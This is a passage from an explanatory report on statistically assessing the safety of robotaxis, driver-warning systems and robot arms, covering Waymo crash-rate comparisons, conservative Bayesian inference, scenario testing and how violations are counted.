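| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower (37% to 89% lower) |
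| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher (87% lower to 274% higher) |

San Francisco's smaller reduction may reflect the choice of human benchmark more than the cars' performance. Waymo drove mainly in the city itself, while the human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay. The mix of cities does not explain the overall result. Human drivers covering the same number of miles in each of the four cities would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

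### What a small fleet can show

Waymo's early record in Austin, two crashes in 0.6 million miles, is typical of the evidence a new robotaxi company can offer. It was consistent with the cars being anywhere from eight times as safe as human drivers to nearly four times as dangerous. Eighteen months and 20 million miles later, Waymo's own figures for Austin showed airbag crashes 90% below the human rate and injury crashes 84% below. The early result was noise, and chance could just as easily have made the cars look safer than they were.

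Even a calculation that imprecise is impossible for other companies, because they must report their crashes but not their miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that outsiders therefore can't know how often these companies' cars crash. Cruise, a company owned by General Motors that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that the researchers judged possibly reportable, most of them in San Francisco. At the human crash rate for that city, 41 crashes correspond to about 17 million miles, so Cruise did better than human drivers if it drove much further than that and worse if it drove much less. Zoox, another robotaxi developer, had 10 possibly reportable crashes, but none is in the study's driverless group, so they can't be used to judge how its cars behave without a person on board.

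How far would a small operator have to drive? With no crashes of the given kind, and with human rates like those above, the distances are:

| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable | 4.06 | 0.7 million |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Fatal | 0.022 | 136 million |

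We can therefore learn something about a fleet's rate of ordinary crashes from one or two million miles of driving, if the operator publishes the mileage. Having no serious injuries over that distance would be very weak evidence that the rate of serious injuries is low.

### Objections to the comparison

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has written two books on the safety of autonomous vehicles, lists the human baseline among several threats to any conclusion that they are acceptably safe. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) notes that the human crash rate varies widely with circumstances and that companies have an incentive to pick one that makes their cars look safe. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.28. Waymo adds an allowance for the 32% of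 injury crashes that people do not report, and it gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. Both adjustments are reasonable, but together with the smaller area Waymo uses, they raise the benchmark fivefold. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below the higher figure and 48% below the lower one. At Teoh and colleagues' unadjusted rates, human drivers would have had about 380 injury crashes over all of Waymo's miles in the four cities they studied. Waymo had 176, less than half as many.

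The average driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that its cars replace the driving people actually do, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock. If the same were true of serious crashes, and drunk drivers covered almost no miles, a rough calculation suggests that removing them would cut the expected number of serious crashes from 58 to 34. The three that occurred would still be 91% fewer. The same adjustment would cut the expected number of fatal crashes from six to three and a half, and the two that occurred are not remarkably few by comparison. To compare its cars with newer and safer vehicles, Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its injury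 claims were 90% below those for recent models.

Waymo reports its own crashes, so readers may suspect that some are missing. Cruise did not fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian, and NHTSA took action against it. But concealing an injury crash is risky when the law requires a report and the car has recorded the crash. The known bias also makes Waymo look worse, because its benchmarks for serious-injury and airbag crashes are not adjusted for human crashes that the police never hear about. Missing police reports are a bigger concern for the serious-injury count, which includes only three crashes, so counting one missed crash would raise the rate by a third. They do not affect the counts of airbag crashes or of injuries in general.

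Crashes involving an empty car are less likely to injure anyone because there are fewer people to hurt. In the insurers' study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when people were inside. Avoiding injuries this way benefits the public but isn't evidence of better driving. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

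The choice of roads limits these comparisons more firmly. All of them exclude freeways from both the Waymo and human data, because Waymo had driven too little on them, and none of the cities gets much snow. Even on ordinary streets, the match is imperfect. In the insurers' study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Waymo's cars may spend more time on slow roads, where crashes do less harm, but no one has human mileage by speed limit to check this. Weighting by district corrects part of the difference, but covering freeways and snow requires more miles driven in those conditions.

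Averages can also hide a danger to particular people. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally, according to Humanoid Liability. Federal accident investigators have opened a case on a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Waymo's table counts only crashes, so it leaves out cars that pass a school bus without hitting a child. It also leaves out cars that block emergency vehicles. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), published on thevergetoday.pages.dev, describes one that blocked an ambulance for two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

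Waymo can answer that crashes with injured pedestrians are down by 93%, to 7 where human drivers would have had 93. That is strong evidence about pedestrians in general but very weak evidence about children getting off a bus, who make up a tiny share of the people a robotaxi meets. The useful denominator for that risk is the number of stopped buses the cars encountered, which Waymo's safety page does not give. Tracking violations per stopped bus would have exposed the fault long before tracking injuries per million miles could.

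### Do the old miles count?

The cars driving in June 2026 differed from those that drove the first of the 271.3 million miles. Koopman suggests that every software update, perhaps one a week, may invalidate the experience gathered before it, and that changes in the surroundings may do the same. The cart maker faces the same problem on a much smaller scale after adjusting the brake. Some of the hardware has changed too. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* describes a July 2026 collision in Las Vegas involving a newer type of vehicle than the Jaguars in the Los Angeles and Atlanta reports.

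Waymo defends pooling by noting that researchers who study automatic emergency braking routinely combine the systems of several manufacturers. Pooling is a good way to measure a technology's average past performance. Waymo agrees that whether the latest release is safe is a separate question, and it relies on tests and reviews before each release to answer it.

The road data can answer part of it. Most of the miles are recent. The total stood at 127 million at the end of September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), so more than half of the distance dates from the nine months after that. An earlier version of the safety page, from Waymo, covers the period to March 2026, and subtracting it from the June version isolates a single quarter. In those 50.7 million miles the count of injury crashes rose by 27,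 the count of airbag crashes by 14 and the count of serious crashes by none. (Later corrections could change these numbers slightly.)

Even without the data from before April 2026, the injury rate is 0.53 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. There were no serious crashes in that quarter, which puts the upper bound on their rate at 0.059 per million miles, 72% below the human rate. Even if there were also no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 5.9 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

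A week of driving is enough to detect only a very large increase in risk. Waymo's cars drove about 3.9 million miles a week that spring. They would have 2 or 3 injury crashes a week at their usual rate and about 15 at the human rate, so an update that made them as bad as human drivers would stand out within days. An update that doubled the risk would not stand out, since it would cause about five injury crashes a week, and a normal week has a 12% chance of five or more. Because an update can reach the whole fleet, the crashes it causes are also not independent.

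Dropping old miles also makes it possible to cheat by choosing a favorable start date. Both known fatal crashes happened before October 2025. A count starting then covers about 144 million miles with no known fatal crash, giving an upper bound of 2.1 per 100 million miles, just under the human rate of 2.2. The claim about deaths fails on the full record and would pass here only because the count leaves out nearly half the evidence, including both fatal crashes. A cut-off is fair only if it follows a real change in the car and someone chose it without looking at the crashes. Alternatively, Bayesian methods allow analysts to keep the old miles at a reduced weight agreed in advance.

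## Self-driving cars with few miles: adding evidence from outside the road test

Suppose a developer's self-driving cars have covered one million miles without a death. By the rule of three, the upper bound on their death rate is about 275 times the human rate. Lowering the bound to the human rate would take 275 million miles without a death, which the developer can't collect without first putting many cars on the road.

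But the developer has evidence besides the mileage. Engineers have checked the code, tested the sensors and run the car through simulated emergencies, and an earlier version may have driven in another city. Statisticians have several ways to use such evidence to support a claim about safety. Each method replaces missing miles with an assumption, so the main thing to find out is which assumption the claim depends on.

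### A partial belief and the worst prior that fits it

A Bayesian calculation can combine earlier evidence with road miles, but nobody can justify a complete prior for the death rate, and when there are few or no deaths, the prior's details strongly affect the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below our target". Of the many priors that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

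Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, worked out the method for self-driving cars. Let $\epsilon$ be the developer's target, $\theta$ the prior confidence that the car meets it, and $p$ the less strict rate that the developer wants to claim. If there are no deaths in $n$ miles, the worst prior has only two points. It puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$, the highest rate that still meets the target, and the rest just above $p$, the lowest rate that breaks the claim. No other pair of rates is harder to tell apart by driving. The final confidence in the claim is

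$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Their main example goes as follows:

1. The claim is that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, so $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ deaths per mile. The target is a hundred times lower, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets it.
2. Before any driving, the odds in favour of the car are therefore 9 to 1.
3. Each clean mile raises the odds slightly, and $n$ clean miles multiply them by about $e^{(p-\epsilon)n}$.
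4. A final confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11.
5. Since $\ln 2.11$ is 0.747, the distance is $0.747/(1.079 \times 10^{-8})$, or 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of the ordinary requirement of 275 million miles. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million. The same formula gives the other figures below.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the target | Clean miles needed, target 100 times safer than humans | Clean miles needed, target 10 times safer |
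|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 524 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 300 million |
| 80% | 144 million | 159 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 76 million |
| 94% | 18 million | 20 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The required mileage depends heavily on the prior confidence and hardly at all on the choice of target. Raising the prior confidence from 90% to 94% cuts the required driving by about 50 million miles, yet few people could explain why they were 94% confident rather than 90%. At 95%, the developer doesn't need to drive at all, because the assessor already believed the claim.

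For the developer with a million clean miles, the formula raises a prior confidence of 90% to only 90.1%, so the claim about deaths would come almost entirely from the prior. The method is more useful for events that happen more often. Humans have 1.61 airbag crashes per million miles. If the developer starts out 90% confident that its car is a hundred times better, it needs under half a million clean miles to show that the car beats the human rate, instead of 1.9 million. Zhao and colleagues also consider vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, where a claim of less than one failure per thousand miles might be enough. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets a target of one failure per ten thousand miles, the claim needs about 830 clean miles instead of 3,000.

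As a source for the 90% figure, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest using the fraction of earlier systems that turned out to be free of dangerous faults after passing similar checks. They place most hope in safety monitors that don't use machine learning, such as a device that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by established methods. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting much the same evidence about earlier systems.

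The longest driverless record, Waymo's, counts against the more ambitious belief. Its cars were in at least two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. A fleet involved in fatal crashes at a hundredth of the human rate would have about one chance in 600 of being in two or more over that distance. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance would be 12%. These figures include crashes regardless of blame, and a developer could instead define the target by crashes that the car causes. Still, the tenfold target is much easier to defend, and at 90% confidence it requires only 7 million extra miles.

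After a single death, the worst prior puts the believed-good car at the lowest physically possible rate instead of at the target, because a death is least likely if the car is nearly perfect. Zhao, Robu and their co-authors set this floor at $10^{-15}$ deaths per mile, to allow for burst tyres and other failures that no software can prevent. With one death and 90% prior confidence, their formula requires about 1.6 billion miles to support the human rate, while the ordinary bound requires 435 million. With a floor of $10^{-12}$, the formula would require about 920 million. The choice of floor made no difference while the record was clean, but now it changes the answer by hundreds of millions of miles, and I doubt that anyone could defend a particular value.

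The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the target itself, however many miles the car drives, because the assessor's belief gives no information about how far below the target the rate might be.

### Moving to another city, season or version

Robotaxi companies have to decide how much their old miles count after a change of city or software. The 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues adds one more belief for this, the confidence $\phi$ that the new city or software version is no worse than the old one. For example, the developer with 90% prior confidence who has completed 69 million clean miles in city A may now want to make the same claim about city B.

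| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Clean miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the driving required. The worst prior puts that point on the case where the car is almost perfect in A and just over the limit in B. Only driving in B can rule out this case, because clean miles in A are no evidence against it.

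In the same case, if $\phi$ is below 100%, adding clean miles in A at first reduces the distance needed in B but eventually increases it without limit. This is odd, because more clean miles in the first city should not leave a developer worse off in the second. It happens because a very long clean record suggests that the car is exceptionally safe in A, and under the worst prior only a little of that safety may carry over to B. That prior is deliberately pessimistic about how the two rates are related, and an assessor who could state more about the relation would avoid the problem.

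*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a similar method to much smaller numbers. A car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and each trial is a scenario, meaning a short stretch of traffic. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which supports 90% confidence that summer is no worse. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The claim to be supported is a failure rate of at most one in 1,000. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. A developer moving from summer to winter could hardly use the argument, because it would be implausible that winter is no worse.

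### Letting a fleet grow

At the outset, developers usually need to know only whether a car is safe enough for the next few months, not for its whole service life. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further operation an initial period without mishaps can justify. If a small fleet runs without a mishap, that supports running a somewhat larger fleet, and if the larger fleet also has no mishaps, it can grow again. The developer chooses what counts as a mishap, from a breach of the safety threshold to a fatal crash.

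The calculation starts from $P$, the prior probability that the self-driving system has no dangerous fault and so never causes a mishap. Suppose the fleet has completed some amount of clean operation and the developer plans $k$ times as much again. If a faulty car had probability $s$ of getting through the first period, the probability that the next one is also free of mishaps is

$$\frac{P + (1-P)\,s^{1+k}}{P + (1-P)\,s}.$$

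Nobody knows $s$, so the method takes the value that makes this probability lowest. The table gives the $P$ a developer needs to reach a required chance of a clean next stage.

| Next stage, as a multiple of clean operation so far | $P$ for a 90% chance | $P$ for 95% | $P$ for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 72% | 93% |
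| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |

The required prior confidence is well below the resulting confidence for short steps but nearly the same for long ones, where the clean record therefore contributes little. Without some belief that the car might be fault-free, the worst case gives no assurance.

In the paper's example for an ordinary road car, each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month. The developer is 80% confident that the car causes no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, a rate close to zero for a short test, and wants a 90% chance of getting through each stage. That allows $k = 3$. One car runs in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If there are no accidents, the fleet has then driven for 13 vehicle-months, which justifies 39 more, or 4.3 further months for the nine cars.

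The second month shows where the accepted 10% risk comes from. The risk is highest when a faulty car has about a 61% chance of a clean first month. A worse car would probably have had a mishap already, and a better one would be less likely to have one later. The chance of a clean first month is then $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.61$, or 92%, and after it the probability that the car is faulty falls from 20% to 13%. A faulty car would have about a 78% chance of a mishap during the next three vehicle-months, and 78% of 13% is about 10%.

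The first month has no earlier mishap-free operation to draw on, so only the prior limits the risk of a mishap, which could be as high as 20%. The total risk over all the stages stays just above 20%, because nearly all of the later risk comes from the same 20% chance that the car was faulty from the start. That may be tolerable if the mishap is a breach of minimum distance with a safety driver on board, but I can't see how anyone would defend it if the mishap is a death.

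A growing fleet quickly uses up the amount of further operation that past evidence supports. In another example, five vehicles run for two years, and prior confidence of 92% supports five times as much further operation with a 95% chance of no mishap. That is 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for the five vehicles. If a factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet completes those 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year extends this to more than 15 months.

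The argument holds only if the vehicle and its use stay the same and early operation is a fair sample of later operation. One test car can't sample every region the fleet will serve. The argument also fails after a single mishap, because a fault-free car would never have had one. Bishop and colleagues think a truck in an open-cast mine meets these conditions much better than a car for the general public. They reason that the car's software changes often and its control functions are too complex for anyone to believe they are faultless. For the road car, they offer the method only for the early stages, and they leave open how confidence should recover after a mishap.

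### Testing the parts

A collision with an obstacle needs both an obstacle and a car that fails to brake for it, and a developer can measure the two separately. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, use the example of a car on a straight road that has to stop for stationary objects:

$$\text{collisions per km} \;\leq\; \text{obstacles per km} \times \text{probability of missing an obstacle}.$$

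If road surveys show fewer than 0.01 obstacles per kilometre, and sensor tests show that the car misses fewer than one in 1,000 of them, the collision rate is below one per 100,000 kilometres. Either limit could be wrong, and in the worst case their chances of error add up. To claim the collision rate at 95% confidence, the developer can establish each limit at 97.5%.

For a limit of one collision per million kilometres at 90% confidence, a direct test would take 2.3 million kilometres without a collision. But in one of the paper's calculations, about 16,000 sensor samples and 26,500 kilometres of surveyed road give each factor an 80% chance of passing, if the true values are half of their limits. The survey doesn't require a self-driving car, and the developer can keep using it when the sensors change.

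The car checks the road many times as it approaches an obstacle, but Vaicenavicius and colleagues give it credit for only one check. Whatever hides an object from one camera frame probably hides it from the next, as with the flight programs that failed on the same inputs. Treating ten checks as independent, each with a 0.001 chance of missing the obstacle, would put the probability that all ten miss it at $10^{-30}$. To prove that a car is unsafe, they do assume independent checks, because that assumption is more favourable to the car.

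The result depends mostly on whether the test obstacles resemble the ones on the road. Suppose 2% of real obstacles are dark tyres on unlit roads, the car misses one in five of them, and the test set contains none. They add 0.004 to the miss rate, which makes the true collision rate up to five times the claimed limit. Vaicenavicius and colleagues present their example as a teaching case. It leaves out moving traffic and treats needless braking as harmless, although it may cause a rear-end crash. A real car would need more factors, with more chances that they depend on each other.

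Even counting the misses can be difficult. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. After an intervention, nobody sees what would have happened without it, and a safe outcome does not show that the intervention was necessary. The maker of the hospital cart had the same difficulty with its brake. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened from recorded data and a model of how other road users would have behaved.

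Many logs also leave out the type of failure. In an illustrative record of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses two hazards. A coarser log would show only four errors. Salako and Muhammad find that even conservative use of such logs can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

### A warning system tuned on 30 dangerous cases

A monitor can also come with a guarantee based on very little data. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) show that 30 dangerous situations are enough to tune a driver warning system so that it misses no more than 5% of dangers, although this guarantee differs from an upper bound.

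The system predicts where the surrounding cars will go and gives each situation a score, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car. It warns when the score is low. The developer collects 30 recorded cases in which another car came too close and checks the score each received beforehand. In the simplest version, the system warns unless a new situation scores higher than all 30.

Now suppose a new danger arises, from the same mix of circumstances as the 30. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the ranking. The system misses it only if it takes the top place, which has a probability of 1/31, or 3.2%. In general, with $M$ dangerous cases and a tuning parameter $\epsilon$, the probability of missing the next danger is at most

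$$\epsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}.$$

This needs no assumption about the quality of the predictions. But the 3.2% is an average over all the sets of 30 cases that the developer might have collected, and the developer has only one. If that set happens to include a danger that looks safe, the system will be cautious and miss almost nothing, but if all the dangers in it are obvious, the system will stay silent too often. If the cases are independent, the chance that the finished system misses more than a fraction $r$ of dangers is $(1-r)^{30}$, which is 21% for $r = 5\%$. A developer whose system breaks the 5% limit could not tell from the data.

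To be 95% confident about its particular system, a developer needs $0.95^M$ to be no more than 0.05, which takes 59 cases. The same number of clean runs supports a 5% limit for the hospital cart. The average guarantee takes at least 19 cases, roughly a third as many. Luo and colleagues make the gap look much wider because they compare their method with a general-purpose inequality that would require about 600 cases, not with the exact calculation.

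They argue that the average suits an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision. It suits a manufacturer less well, because every car in a fleet shares the same threshold and an unlucky set of cases affects them all. Luo and colleagues reply that the variance of the miss rate was very low across 100 random splits of a driving dataset with about 50 dangerous cases. With the parameter set to 6%, the variance was 0.0014, which is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. Individual splits therefore often missed far more than 6%, although some of the spread comes from the limited number of test cases.

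Lowering the miss rate tends to cause more false alarms. On another driving dataset, with 50 to 70 dangerous cases, false alarms occurred in well under 1% of safe situations. In a test of predicting a robot gripper's failed grasps, a 5% miss rate came with false alarms on 11% of good grasps. With random numbers in place of the gripper's scores, the miss-rate guarantee still held, but the system raised false alarms on at least 90% of good grasps.

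Because the method uses only dangerous cases, its estimate stays valid if danger becomes more or less frequent, but not if the nature of those cases changes. The average can also hide poor performance in some conditions. A system that misses 1% of dangers in dry weather and 20% in rain still averages under 3% if one danger in ten occurs in rain. To convert a miss rate into a crash rate, the developer also has to know how often dangers arise and how drivers respond to a warning.

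### Why passing chosen scenarios gives no violation rate

Because dangerous situations are rare on the road, developers build them in simulators or on test tracks. They divide driving into kinds of scenario, such as a car cutting in ahead, and test examples of each until they have covered every kind. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that full coverage shows which situations the developer has tried, and leaves the remaining risk unknown. The probability of failure in a randomly chosen real scenario is

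$$\theta = \sum_i \theta_i\, w_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probability of failure in scenarios of kind $i$ and $w_i$ is that kind's share of real driving. The shares make up the operational profile, and a list of passed tests does not contain them.

The estimated failure rate depends on how often each kind of scenario occurs in real driving. In an invented example, a developer runs 100 scenarios of each of three kinds. The car never fails when following traffic, fails twice when another car cuts in, and fails 20 times when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The overall failure rate is 22 in 300, or 7.3%. If real driving consists of 90% following, 9.9% cut-ins and 0.1% hidden pedestrians, the weighted estimate is 0.2%. In a city centre where the shares are 60%, 35% and 5%, the same results give 1.7%.

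Passing everything doesn't remove the problem. If the car had passed all 300 scenarios, the upper bound for following traffic would still be 3.0%, because the developer tested it only 100 times. With a 90% share of driving, that kind alone could contribute a failure rate of 2.7%. Three hundred clean scenarios drawn at random from real driving would have given an upper bound of 1.0%. The chosen scenarios do worse because two thirds of the effort went into a tenth of the driving. (Even the 2.7% assumes that the 100 examples are typical of their kind, which they are not if the developer picked the hardest.)

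Chosen scenarios are usually better for finding faults. Zhao and colleagues compare the two approaches for a fault that affects only one kind of scenario, when the developer divides the tests equally among all kinds. With 100 kinds and 1,000 tests, for example, each kind gets ten tests.

| Affected kind's share of real driving | Failures within that kind | Chance that chosen scenarios find the fault | Chance that 1,000 random scenarios find it |
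|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 65% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 10% | 86% |

The second fault causes 200 times as many failures on the road, and testing the chosen scenarios probably won't reveal it. Finding more faults may therefore not make a car much safer, especially if many of them are like the software faults that cause an error once in 5,000 years.

Simulation adds one more gap, between the simulated car and the real one. In an example from the same paper, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developer wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than 2 percentage points, but the data give only 83%. After improvements to the simulator, the comparison meets the 95% requirement, and the developer runs 50,000 more simulated scenarios and finds near misses in 2.83% of them.

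Sampling error is now tiny, but the permitted difference of 2 percentage points remains. Allowing for it in both directions gives a 90% interval of 0.7% to 5.0% for the real rate. A 90% Wilson interval from the 500 real scenarios alone runs from 2.3% to 5.0%, so the 50,000 simulated scenarios did not lower the upper limit.

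## Robot arms: counting violations and comparing systems over 10 to 50 runs

Testing a real robot arm costs far less than driving a car for a million miles, but somebody has to put the objects back after every run. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, say a test usually has 10 to 60 runs. With so few runs, the result can depend on how the tester counts violations and when they decide to stop.

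### 602 violations or two

Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, tested a simulated arm that picks up a red block and sets it down in a marked zone. Joy introduced faults on purpose, including out-of-date sensor readings, a slipping grip, corrupted plans and target positions shifted beyond the arm's reach. A safety monitor watched for contact forces above 3,000 newtons and for blocks leaving the permitted workspace. Only the shifted targets led to violations. For the largest shift, Joy reports the same events in three units:

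| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Simulation steps in violation | 602 |
| Unsafe monitor scans | 124 |
| Incidents | 2 |

The simulator takes 240 steps a second, so 602 unsafe steps add up to about 2.5 seconds. The monitor merges these steps into incidents. An incident opens at the first unsafe step and closes only after 15 safe steps in a row (a sixteenth of a second).

Of the three counts, only the number of incidents is close to a count of independent events. Successive steps, like successive glucose readings, are nearly copies of each other. If the 602 steps were independent events, the expected number in another test of the same size would lie between 555 and 652 (a two-sided 95% Poisson interval). For two incidents, the interval is 0.24 to 7.2. The first interval is misleadingly narrow, because a simulator with twice as many steps per second would double the count without any change in the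 arm.

The length of the merging window is a convention, so other lengths are worth trying. Joy varied it from 1 to 60 steps and always got two incidents, because the violations continued without a break. If a different arm tapped a shelf ten times with 20 clean steps between taps, there would be ten incidents with a 15-step window and one with a 30-step window.

Even Joy's two incidents may not be independent. Their 602 steps and 124 scans are exactly double the 301 steps and 62 scans of a single incident elsewhere in the study. Because the monitor tracks each unsafe condition separately, it may have recorded one excursion as two simultaneous incidents.

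A bigger problem is that the repeated runs with shifted targets were copies of one run. Joy ran each setting five times, but the block's position, the shift and the simulated physics were all fixed, so the block ended up at exactly the same distance from its goal every time. The incident counts are presumably per run, because five identical runs can't total two incidents. At the smaller shifts, one of the two planning programs had no violations in five runs. Five independent trials would give an upper bound of 45% on its violation rate, but one trial gives a bound of 95%, so the result is almost no evidence about other positions of the block.

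### Arms that never reach the risky step

Once the incidents are counted, they need a denominator. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, propose one for household robots. Their monitor checks 20 rules, many of them about the order of events. For example, a gripper that has touched raw meat must not then touch a clean plate, and the robot must not put food into a microwave that already holds some. Each rule has a trigger, such as touching the meat, that creates an opportunity to break it. Huang and colleagues report several measures:

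| Measure | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per opportunity | Violations divided by triggered events | Unreliable if the robot triggers few events |
| Violation rate per episode | Share of runs with at least one violation | Treats one lapse and ten alike |
| Time in an unsafe state | Share of a run's time steps in violation | A long uneventful run dilutes it |
| Duration | Average number of unsafe steps per run | Comparable only if runs are about equally long |
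| Coverage | Share of the rules triggered in human demonstrations that the robot also triggers | Measures how much the run tested, not how safe it was |

Coverage matters because a robot that stalls early has few chances to break a rule. In an invented example, two arms each get 50 runs at loading a microwave. Arm A reaches the microwave in 5 runs and breaks the rule in 2 of them, while arm B reaches it in 45 and breaks the rule in 9. A's violation rate is 4% across all runs, compared with 18% for B, but among runs that reach the microwave it is 40%, compared with 20% for B. Arm A may therefore be twice as likely as B to break the rule when it has the opportunity, though with only 5 opportunities its rate could be anywhere from 5% to 85%.

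Huang and colleagues tested seven policies, which are trained programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They ran each policy 50 times per task, all in simulation. Five policies attempted 50 tasks in RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchens, for a total of 2,500 runs each. All seven attempted 40 tasks from LIBERO, a simpler collection.

Depending on the policy, 29% to 42% of runs in the kitchens broke at least one rule, compared with 3% to 27% on LIBERO. Runs that failed at the task had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful runs, which still had 0.7 to 4.1 per 100 opportunities. From the shortest to the longest kitchen tasks, the share of runs with a violation rose fivefold, from 12% to 60%, while violations per opportunity rose about two and a half times, from 3 to 7.5 per 100. Much of the fivefold rise therefore came from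 the robots having more opportunities to break a rule in longer tasks.

An experiment with safety instructions shows that the rate per run can be misleading. Huang and colleagues added either a short or a long warning to one policy's instructions. Both warnings told the robot to put safety above finishing the task.

| Instructions | Tasks completed | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation per completed task |
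|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.9% | 71.8% | 1.6 |
| Short warning | 26.4% | 69.4% | 2.6 |
| Long warning | 6.9% | 65.1% | 9.4 |

Judged by violations alone, the long warning made the robot slightly safer. But it also stopped the robot from finishing most of its tasks, and without the number of opportunities nobody can tell whether the remaining work was any more careful. Huang and colleagues call the result exploratory. (The same policy has a violation in only 35.5% of runs elsewhere in the paper, so these percentages are useful only for comparison with each other.)

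The paper's comparison of training methods supports the same conclusion. A version of one model that had seen no demonstrations of the target tasks completed 17.8% of them and never broke a rule about reaching into cupboards or appliances, probably because it seldom got far enough to do so. Such violations appeared once training included the demonstrations, which raised completion to as much as 54.7%. Across all the rules together, the violation rate stayed between 4.9 and 5.5 per 100 opportunities while the completion rate tripled.

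Dividing by opportunities also has drawbacks. A clumsy robot drops things and grasps them again, and each retry adds to the denominator. In the kitchen tests, failed runs triggered more events in total than successful runs of similar complexity but covered fewer of the rules. Violations per opportunity can also exceed one. The figure for contamination was 1.15 to 1.96, because a robot with a dirty gripper can touch one clean thing after another. The measure is then not a probability, so the binomial bounds don't apply. Violations also cluster within runs, and kitchen runs that broke the contact rule did so 3 to 4.5 times on average. For an upper bound, it is safer to treat each run as one trial and report the number of opportunities beside it.

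Huang and colleagues conclude that the most capable policies are often the least safe per opportunity. On LIBERO the opposite held, with a correlation of −0.99 between success and violations. In the kitchens the correlation was +0.66. The 12,500 runs measured each of the five policies there well, but five policies are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and it could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.97.

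The rates also depend on what the monitor leaves out. It counts forbidden contact only after more than 20 consecutive frames, which is over a second, and it has no force limit. A hard knock lasting half a second is therefore not a violation, whereas Joy's monitor would count it at once if the force exceeded 3,000 newtons, so the two studies' collision rates can't be compared. When Huang and colleagues doubled the 20-frame window to 40, the monitor's agreement with a human reviewer fell from 100% to 75%.

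That reviewer had checked all 81 violations that the monitor found in recordings of human demonstrations, and 19 of the cases it passed, and agreed with the monitor every time. The 81 agreements are good evidence that the monitor rarely raises false alarms, but with only 19 passed cases checked, up to 14.6% of passed cases could still have been violations. That is more than twice the 6.6% of cases that the monitor flagged for the policies in the kitchens.

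### Is 70% better than 60%?

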